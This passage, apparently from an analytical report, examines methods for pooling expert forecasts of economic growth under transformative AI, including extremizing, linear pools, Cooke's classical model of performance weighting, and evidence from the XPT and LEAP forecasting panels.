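For Carla and David, n is 2 and r is 0, so the factor is 2, and doubling the average's distance from 2.5% gives actual growth exactly. For 35 forecasters who share half of their evidence, the factor is 1.9. It falls to 1.1 if they share 90%, and to 1 if they share all of it, in which case the average needs no correction. Neyman and Roughgarden's 1.73 is right for a large panel only when its members share a little under 60% of their evidence.

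Neyman suspects that analysts should extremize less when forecasters agree closely, because agreement suggests that they know the same things. Ungar and colleagues likewise argue that there may be no reason to change a forecast that everyone shares. If all the forecasters overreact to the same evidence, the analyst should instead move the average towards the baseline, which Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017) call antiextremizing.

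In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) tested several formulas in simulations where they knew how each forecast arose. If two forecasters have independent evidence about the same question, the analyst should multiply their odds, after adjusting for a shared starting point. If they have the same evidence, she should take the geometric mean of their odds. If they describe alternative situations, only one of which applies, she should take the weighted average of their probabilities. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, these rules give 63%, 57% and 55%. All three are above 50%, so a test that only counted correct yes/no predictions would score them equally.

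### Applying the results to growth forecasts

Nearly all the tests used questions that resolved within weeks or months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Many of the yes/no questions were also about events that some people knew much more about than others, and extremizing works best on such questions. Ungar and colleagues contrast them with forecasts of exchange rates, where experts do little better than newspaper readers because everyone shares most of the uncertainty. Growth in the late 2040s looks more like an exchange rate in this respect, although people at AI companies have some private information.

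Economists probably share much of their evidence and many of their mistakes, which would explain why averaging improved the Philadelphia Fed survey's forecasts so little. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging made geopolitical forecasts more accurate almost entirely by cancelling random noise. Averaging does little to correct a bias shared by a whole discipline, and extremizing can make that bias worse.

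AI specialists give a median forecast of 5.3% growth for the late 2040s under rapid progress. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 away from the recent average of 2.4% raises this to 7.4%. That would be a good correction if the specialists had reached their forecasts from separate evidence. If they had all relied on the same mistaken assumption about automated research, and growth turned out to be 3.5%, extremizing would increase their error from 1.8 percentage points to 3.9.

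Choosing the baseline is a bigger problem. Satopää and Ungar (2015) recommend extremizing forecasts of quantities away from the value someone would expect without any of the forecasters' evidence, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* makes a similar point about probabilities. An analyst can estimate that baseline for political questions from how often past questions resolved as yes, but much of the forecasters' disagreement about an economy with transformative AI is over what the baseline should be.

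The choice of baseline makes a large difference for extreme growth. The linear pool of individual forecasts gives growth above 10% a 7% chance in the rapid scenario. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 on the log-odds scale lowers this to 1.1% if the baseline is 50%, but raises it to 25% if the baseline is 1% and to 64% if it is 0.1%. Since we can't tell from the data which baseline is right, it seems better not to extremize these forecasts at all.

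The case for the linear pool, which averages probabilities, is stronger for AI-driven growth than its test record suggests. It makes the combined forecast too wide when forecasters are calibrated, but at a 20-year horizon they are more likely to be overconfident, as the COVID-19 models were. Howerton's simulation and Tammet's rules also both favour averaging probabilities when forecasters with rival theories disagree, such as economists who expect bottlenecks to limit growth and specialists who expect automated research to remove them.

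Howerton and colleagues also suggest combining the methods when forecasters form clusters, with one formula within each cluster and another across clusters. An analyst could average quantiles within each profession to remove noise, then take a linear pool of the professions. A similar method, pooling the three groups' median percentiles, gave only a 1.7% chance of growth above 10% in the rapid scenario, partly because it treats the wide split among AI specialists as noise. Grouping respondents by what they expect, such as whether AI will automate research, would fit the method's assumptions better than grouping them by profession.

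## How does performance weighting work, and does it beat equal weights?

Performance weighting tests forecasters and gives more weight to those who do well, whereas headcounts and equal shares ignore how good they are. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology from the late 1980s. Expert panels commissioned by governments and companies have used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets, and researchers have used it to forecast very long-run economic growth. It is called classical after classical hypothesis testing, because Cooke treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the data support her.

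### From answers to weights

Experts on such a panel answer seed questions before or among the questions that the client cares about. They don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that must forecast the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. A good seed question would be what the share was in recent years, asked a month before the World Health Organization publishes the figure.

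For each quantity, the expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell. With N seed questions, shares s₁ to s₄ in the four ranges, and expected shares p₁ to p₄, she calculates

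D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero if the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert, D roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a D at least as large as hers by chance.

Suppose Elena and Frank each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across Elena's four ranges. Her D is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would need 4.5 answers in each middle range. The true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across Frank's ranges, so six of the ten lie outside his 90% intervals, when he should have expected one. His D is 15.0 and his score is about 0.002.

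The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave, including the true answer if it lies further out, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. She spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four ranges and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole range:

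information = f₁ ln(f₁/r₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/r₂) + f₃ ln(f₃/r₃) + f₄ ln(f₄/r₄)

Here f₁ to f₄ are the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range's width that the four parts cover. Suppose one seed question is about next year's growth, and the panel's extended range runs from −1.8% to 7.8%. Elena's percentiles of 1%, 2.5% and 4% give her an information score of 0.76, and Frank's percentiles of 2%, 2.5% and 3% give him 1.72. The analyst averages each expert's information scores over all the seed questions, then sets weights proportional to calibration times information. If Elena and Frank each got the same information score on the other nine questions as on this one, the result would be as follows.

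| | Elena | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| Product | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Frank's narrow intervals more than double his information score, but this hardly helps him, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. With five experts and ten seed questions, calibration scores typically span four orders of magnitude. Information therefore matters mainly for choosing between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

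Frank would probably lose even his 0.5%, because the analyst also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, she tries each expert's calibration score, builds the resulting linear pool, and scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke's theory requires a positive cut-off to make honesty an expert's best long-run strategy, but it does not determine its value. According to Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, the statistician Simon French suggested this search.

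The analyst can also set separate weights for each question, using each expert's information score on that question instead of their average score. An expert who knows little about a subject can then reduce their own influence by giving a wide interval. This still follows the rule that a linear pool must use the same weights for every event, because the weights vary between quantities but not between outcomes of the same quantity.

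### How much can ten questions show?

The calibration score is a noisy measure of skill. On ten questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the true answer only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of missing two or fewer, and so appearing reasonably well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more.

Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical intervals for ten questions and differed only in four medians, which the second expert got exactly right. A true answer that equals the median counts as falling in the lower range, so the counts for the second expert's four ranges were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her calibration score was 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the first expert. Hanea and Nane conclude that calibration scores should not be used to make fine distinctions between experts who pass the usual 5% test. But the weights do make such distinctions: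 an expert who scores 0.83 gets about twice the weight of one who scores 0.39 with equally narrow intervals. They also note that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten seed questions, and recommend at least 15 for most studies, compared with the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested.

The score also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. In one panel on how radioactive particles settle from the air, 13 of the 14 true answers were above the equally weighted pool's median, and the pool's calibration score was 0.001. If an analyst took all her seed questions from a single unexpected boom, cautious economists would score similarly badly for what was really one mistake.

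The 2026 growth survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, which would make the test weaker. The expected shares would be 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, so with the same counts Elena would score a perfect 1 and Frank about 0.05 instead of 0.002. With few seed questions, asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles detects overconfidence better.

### Tests on the questions that set the weights

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collects 45 panels with 521 experts, which analysts had run for clients on subjects such as space debris, groundwater pollution and Dutch flood defences. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels, where the score is the product of calibration and information. In 27 panels, performance weights scored higher than both equal weights and the best individual expert.

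Much of this advantage arises because the tests are in-sample. They score the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and the analyst chose the cut-off to maximise that score. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found a similar result for 33 newer panels, run between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights outscored equal weights in 32 of them, with a typical score 3.4 times as high.

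### Tests on fresh questions

An out-of-sample test scores the pool on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Ideally these would be the client's own questions, but clients usually consult experts because the answers won't be known in time. Researchers therefore set aside some of the seed questions for the test and calculate the weights from the rest.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to run such a test on the model. He hid one seed question at a time in 14 of the panels. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine, and luck alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then applied the same method to 28 panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the test to 40 panels.

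Cooke replied that testing performance weights by hiding one question at a time is biased against them. When the analyst hides a question, the experts who answered it badly gain weight, and she then tests the new weights on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times in ten tosses. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so they have equal weight and their pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst hides one tail, the first expert's weight rises to four-fifths, and the pool gives tails only a 32% chance. Hiding each toss in turn makes the performance-weighted forecast look about 90 times less likely to be right over all ten tosses than the original 50% forecast.

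The coin example is extreme because the experts are equally good and the tosses are exactly balanced. When scores add up question by question, hiding one question at a time is a fair test on average over many samples. The example shows that Clemen's method can badly understate how well performance weights do on a particular panel, but not that it does so on every panel.

In the same reply, Cooke split the seed questions of 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If each method were equally likely to win, performance weights would win at least 20 about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of at least 21 wins. The two halves of a panel share experts, so the 26 comparisons aren't fully independent.

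Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tested every possible division of the seed questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing the weights, using 62 panels. Colson and Cooke corrected errors in that code and applied it to the 33 newer panels. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test them on the other 20%, because those weights are closest to the ones a real study would use. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 panels run since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

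| Panels | Test | Wins for performance weights | Typical score, as a multiple of the score for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 newer panels | Same questions that set the weights | 32 of 33 | 3.4 |
| 62 older and newer panels | Every possible division | 45 of 62 | 2.3 |
| 33 newer panels | Every possible division | 23 of 33 | 1.3 |
| 33 newer panels | 20% of questions hidden | 26 of 33 | 1.4 |
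| 49 newer panels | 20% of questions hidden | 42 of 49 | 1.6 |

Performance weights lose most of their advantage over equal weights when tested on fresh questions, but not all of it. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning at least 42 of 49 panels would be less than one in five million. Results vary widely between panels. In the 33-panel test with 20% of the questions hidden, performance weights scored 7.5 times as high as equal weights in one panel and less than half as high in another.

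The advantage also depends on having enough seed questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with only 20% of them, usually two or three, performance weights beat equal weights in 19 of 33 panels, a result that chance alone would often produce.

### What the winning pools do better

In the 49-panel test, performance-weighted pools beat equally weighted pools on the product of calibration and information, despite scoring lower on calibration. Their average calibration score on fresh questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The performance-weighted pools won because they were about twice as informative, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds to roughly halving the width of a 90% interval.

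Some of the narrowing from performance weighting has little to do with skill. A linear pool is wide partly because its members disagree, so pooling fewer people usually makes it narrower, whoever they are. The test is also weak at detecting intervals that are too narrow. With ten seed questions, each test has only two, which is too few to distinguish an 80% interval from a 90% one. This matters more to someone planning for unusually high growth than to someone who wants a sharp central forecast, because mistaken narrowing removes probability from the extremes.

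Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number forecasts, this time on the questions used to set the weights. The usual practice of averaging the experts' medians did worst. Compared with that, the typical error was about 32% smaller for the median of the equally weighted linear pool and about 39% smaller for the median of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

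One panel shows how much the first step can matter. Analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but both pools had medians close to 200. The average was probably so high because a few experts gave very large numbers, which have less effect on the median of a pool.

The evidence on fresh questions also favours performance weights for central forecasts. According to Colson and Cooke, Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same 62 panels, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

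### Is skill at seed questions the right kind of skill?

Many forecasting researchers were sceptical of unequal weights before these tests. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed two decades of work and found that simple combinations often do well compared with complex ones. A common explanation is that analysts must estimate the weights from little data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it.

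Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, raised similar doubts about the classical model. They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise to base them on. A measure is unreliable if an expert would score differently on another set of seed questions, and invalid if it measures something other than the expertise needed to answer the client's questions.

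Cooke (2015) replied to Bolger and Rowe's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* in a paper of the same title, objecting that the published data on expert performance had played no role in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe asserted in the title of their rejoinder that only experimental evidence would settle the matter. An experiment could randomly assign panels to different methods and compare the results, which no analysis of past panels can do.

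Cooke and colleagues later tested reliability in a different way. If the differences between experts are only luck, then randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members should produce "experts" who differ about as much as the real ones. They shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions, compared with the two or three panels that would be expected by luck. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

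So experts do differ in how well they judge their uncertainty, and many judge it badly. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, which weakens the case for equal weights among people who have never taken such a test. But the shuffling test uses only seed questions, so it can't show whether skill on those questions carries over to the ones we want to forecast. An economist could be consistently good at judging uncertainty about next year's inflation, and that skill could still be no help in judging whether AI will automate research.

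Clemen also asked whether the scheme rewards an expert for reporting her beliefs honestly on each question. With few seed questions, it may not. If all ten true answers fall inside an expert's 90% intervals, five on each side of her medians, she scores 0.55, which is less than Elena got for missing two. An expert who felt sure of all ten answers could improve her score by deliberately giving two absurd intervals. Cooke's proof covers only average honesty over many questions.

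Cooke rejects the obvious fix of scoring each question with a proper scoring rule and adding up the results. Cooke's reply to Clemen compares two weather forecasters who both spread 1,000 forecasts evenly between 5% and 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a quadratic score of 0.665, where higher is better. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below, which is terrible calibration but earns 0.835. Cooke takes this as a reason to distrust such scores. But many users would prefer the second forecaster, since anyone who noticed the pattern could tell exactly when it would rain. The choice depends on whether the analyst will use the experts' probabilities as they are or correct them first.

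### When one or two experts get all the weight

Choosing the best cut-off often leaves nearly all the experts with no weight. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens collected. Colson and Cooke, using weights that vary by question, found the same in 12 of their 33 panels. Colson and Cooke compare the model with the tournament that identified the superforecasters, which in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants.

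Concentrating the weight hasn't hurt performance on the score that Cooke uses. In the 49 newer panels, performance weights typically scored 2.0 times as high as equal weights on fresh questions when one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. A simple average is easiest to beat when a panel has one outstanding expert.

Which expert gets the most weight can depend heavily on the seed questions, though. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of them received all the weight under some sets and none under others. They conclude that such tests validate the method in general but not the particular weights a study produces. In a Dutch study of office rents, one portfolio manager received all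 the weight, and removing any one of eight seed questions changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another.

Clients often ask how an analyst can justify giving zero weight to most of the experts they hired. Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to reply that "zero weight does not mean zero value", because other experts have already contributed what the excluded ones know. The excluded experts also help set the range of possible answers and let the analyst check how much the result depends on any one person.

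This reply works for a panel of people with similar training, but not for one that is split between disciplines. Economists will probably do best if the seed questions are mostly about productivity and investment, and AI specialists if they are mostly about AI capabilities. The pool would then include only one discipline's theory of growth, and it would understate the panel's uncertainty by leaving out the disagreement between disciplines.

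The choice of weights could greatly affect the forecast chance of extreme growth. In the 2026 growth survey's rapid scenario, moving all the weight from economists to AI specialists would double the forecast chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s. Giving all the weight to one person would be riskier still, because individual forecasts of that chance range from well below 1% to at least 50%.

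Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the seed questions across sub-disciplines, or running separate panels if there is enough money. Balanced questions make the test fairer, but the cut-off can still exclude everyone from one discipline. An analyst can lower the cut-off until every expert keeps some weight, as the volcano specialist Willy Aspinall prefers, though the weights on one discipline can still be tiny. Cooke thinks lowering the cut-off this way departs from the theory but admits that it has worked well in practice.

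Cooke and Goossens describe another approach, which they call political consensus. The analyst recruits equal numbers of experts from each group of stakeholders and weights them equally. European and American regulators used this approach in their joint studies of nuclear accidents. It gives each group equal influence, but doesn't account for how good the individual experts are.

An analyst who can find relevant seed questions could combine the two approaches for forecasts of AI-driven growth by using performance weights within each discipline and fixed weights between disciplines. The tests would then reduce the influence of overconfident economists and AI specialists without being used to judge which discipline has the better theory. The gain would probably be greatest among AI specialists, who disagree with one another the most. Each discipline would need enough members and seed questions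 for its own test. The 2026 growth survey's 52 AI specialists would be plenty, since the panels in Cooke's newer data averaged about 11 experts.

A full study with seed questions takes an analyst one to three months of full-time work. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using equal weights instead, as long as the combined forecast is acceptably calibrated, but checking that also requires seed questions.

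## Can a track record be carried over to growth under transformative AI?

Performance weights make sense only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the question that matters. The growth forecasts resolve in 2030 at the earliest, and those on which the groups disagree most resolve in 2050. The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, gives some of the best evidence so far on whether skill carries over. Its organisers recorded participants' short-term forecasts, some of which have now resolved, and their views about the rest of the century.

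### The first results from the XPT

Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The results therefore separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones but do not show whether superforecasters or domain experts are more accurate.

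Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts probably did a little better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept moving as before.

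Seed questions about stable quantities are an awkward basis for weighting growth forecasts, because people who expect little to change do well on them. Someone who always extends the trend would earn a high weight and would then forecast growth of about 2.4% under almost any circumstances. The disagreement over AI is about whether the trend will break, and questions where no trend broke can't show who is good at spotting a break.

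The organisers also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with her estimates of long-term risks, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This has a simple consequence for performance weights, because

weighted mean − plain mean = covariance between weights and forecasts ÷ average weight

If accurate and inaccurate people hold the same range of views, the covariance between accuracy and views is about zero, and weighting by accuracy barely changes the group's average. Weighting could still move the average by chance if one or two people got most of the weight.

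The result doesn't rule out a link between accuracy and long-term views. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would not be statistically significant. Scores based on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and that noise pushes the measured correlation towards zero. The long-term questions were about catastrophes, and nobody has run the same comparison for growth.

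### The four AI questions

The groups nearly tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the eventual outcome of four questions. Three are about scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

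| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four questions were independent, an analyst who started with no preference between the groups could multiply the ratios in the last column and conclude that the experts were about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters to have the better model of AI progress.

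The questions are not independent, though. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated those advances would have missed on every question. If the four questions amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only 2.8, the geometric mean of their individual ratios. If any two questions share half of their information, the four count as about 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio is about 5. That still favours the experts, but a single question on which the superforecasters did better could cancel it.

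Domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists expected more than generalists did from the technology they knew in both climate and AI, but their forecasts were the more accurate ones only in AI.

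One plausible reason is that the AI questions were about what a system could do in a test, while the climate questions depended on factories, prices and customers. Growth under transformative AI depends on both what systems can do and how widely they are adopted. The 2022 record therefore supports trusting AI specialists about capabilities, but gives some reason to discount their views on how fast a technology will spread through the economy.

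One way to follow this advice is to take the probability of rapid AI progress from the specialists and its effect on growth from economists. This would hardly change the growth survey's forecast, because the groups gave rapid progress similar probabilities.

Everyone underestimated AI, and that could matter more than which group's error was smaller. If the right probability of rapid progress were 40%, the growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point using the economists' estimates of its effects, and by about half a point using the specialists'.

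### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

AI has advanced far beyond school competitions since the XPT. LEAP, the monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved at the time. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

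| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3% to 20% | 10% to 50% | 30% to 81% |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The groups largely agreed. For 2030, the median was 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, and the public gave similar answers. Mayland, also a co-author of the LEAP study, explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

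Two proofs followed within 15 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. A group of AI agents produced the proof, Smithsonian magazine reported, and OpenAI verified it with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

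The question may still not have resolved under LEAP's rules. For a yes, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to credibly report a solution found by AI, or by people who testify to substantial help from AI. Most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The Navier–Stokes proof should pass easily because agents wrote it. The Riemann proof would need more judgment, since Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

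The harder condition is the report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) treated the announcement of the Riemann proof as historic but said that rigorous human understanding was still to come. An analyst could read those statements as reports that a solution exists. Mayland and many other forecasters assumed instead that a solution must meet the conditions for the prize, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On that reading, neither proof can count before late 2028, so the 2027 question resolves as no. The 2030 question could still resolve as yes, although the Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years from publication to prize.

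The scores depend heavily on which reading applies. Mayland's 2% for 2027 gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004 under the strict reading and 0.96 under the loose one. The median expert's 10% gets 0.01 and 0.81. Mayland gave a low number because of the two-year rule, not because he thought AI would fail. Someone else may have said 2% because she thought language models could never do creative mathematics. Both would get the same score on a seed question, although only one of them misjudged AI.

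If the 2030 question resolves yes, experts and superforecasters would receive the same penalty of 0.63, so even such a dramatic event would shift weight only within the groups, not between them. Mayland's penalty would be 0.36, and a quarter of experts had put the chance at 50% or more. Many of the high forecasters relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within about a year and a half. The low forecasters mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. The first solution came 20 months after the remark, though from a different company.

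In mid-2025, LEAP also asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The best AI score on its three easier tiers was then 19%. The median expert predicted that the best score would reach 75% by the end of 2030, while the public predicted 50%. Superforecasters predicted much the same as the experts, so this question won't help an analyst choose between those two groups either.

Both mathematics questions share a weakness when used as seed questions for growth. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer on the day it appears, and nobody has to install new equipment, change a law or retrain workers first. Economists who expect slow growth could have predicted both proofs without changing their growth forecasts.

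### What economists' record shows

Economists have a long public record of forecasting growth, while few AI specialists have any. Economists' near-term forecasts, such as those in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, have been decent, although forecasters have rarely predicted a recession a year ahead.

Forecasters' record on lasting changes in the trend is more relevant here, and it is worse. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade as computers and the internet spread, and then by about 1.5% again. Forecasters were late to notice both changes. They raised their long-run estimates only towards the end of the 1990s and kept them high for years after the boom had ended.

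This slowness is partly justified on statistical grounds. Suppose the trend rises by one percentage point and annual figures vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n, so it takes nine years of data for the rise to be twice the standard error. An economist who revised her estimate of the trend after two good years would usually be wrong.

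The same habit would make economists late to recognise an acceleration caused by AI. Their forecasts for 2030 may do well even if their forecasts for 2045–2049 do badly, because extending the trend works until the trend changes. But the productivity boom of the 1990s faded, and anyone who had extended it for 20 years would have been further off than the economists who never believed in it.

### What growth to 2030 can show

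The first growth figures will not help much in judging which group forecasts better. Economists and superforecasters gave identical median percentiles for growth in 2025–2029, so their median forecasts will get the same score whatever growth turns out to be. The AI specialists' percentiles were only slightly different.

Even a boom would be only weak evidence for AI specialists' forecasts over economists'. If growth averaged 5% over the five years, normal curves fitted to these percentiles would favour AI specialists by only 1.2 to 1. Fitting the upper half of each curve to the median and the 90th percentile would raise this to 1.9 to 1. That is weaker evidence than any one of the XPT's four AI questions gave, and both groups thought such growth very unlikely.

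Individual forecasts differ more than the group medians do, so the 2030 figures could still help an analyst weight people within each group. But a single growth rate is only one seed question, and scoring people on it would mostly reward those who happened to guess the business cycle correctly.

The forecasts on which the groups do differ are conditional on rapid AI progress. The groups think there is at least an 80% chance that rapid progress won't happen by 2030, and if it doesn't, nobody can score those forecasts. The growth survey also included some short-term questions, which an analyst could use as seed questions once their answers are known. The results would show which respondents are careful and well calibrated but, for the reasons above, would be much weaker evidence about who has the right theory of growth in a world with very capable machines.

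Forecasters in general have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and the longest looked years rather than decades ahead.

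AI forecasting systems face the same problem of carrying over a track record. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds, including conditional ones. An analyst could add such a system to the panel. Its record would justify about as much confidence on growth in the 2040s as a superforecaster's does, because both records come from short-term questions that resolved.

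### Seed questions closer to growth

Better seed questions would cover the steps between AI capability and growth, and the groups would disagree on them. One LEAP question, on the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide, meets both conditions. The share was an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. For 2027, the median expert forecast 7%, the median superforecaster 2% and the median member of the public 5%. For 2030, they forecast 20%, 8% and 12%, respectively.

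Mayland's answers were 2.2% and 17.3%, which match 0.27% doubling every year. He thought the experts had underestimated the regulations and physical barriers that companies face in each new city. He compared AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Economists make the same argument when they forecast modest growth from rapid AI progress. That argument will look stronger if self-driving cars provide 2% of trips in 2027 and weaker if they provide 7%.

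One such question is not enough, since a single accident or court ruling could determine its outcome. The test could also include other LEAP questions, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI (the median expert forecast 18% by 2030, the median member of the public 10%) and the number of white-collar jobs. The median expert expected those jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, whereas the earlier trend implied 6.8%.

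These questions would help to compare experts with superforecasters, but they may not separate economists from AI specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between types of expert in LEAP's first three surveys, and these were rarely statistically significant. Economists and AI specialists largely agree about how AI will develop and who will use it, but their growth forecasts differ by about two percentage points if progress is rapid. To decide how much weight to give each group, an analyst would need questions about the steps between AI adoption and growth, such as productivity in the industries that adopt AI first, or how much investment follows when a task becomes cheap.

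### Scoring forecasters against one another

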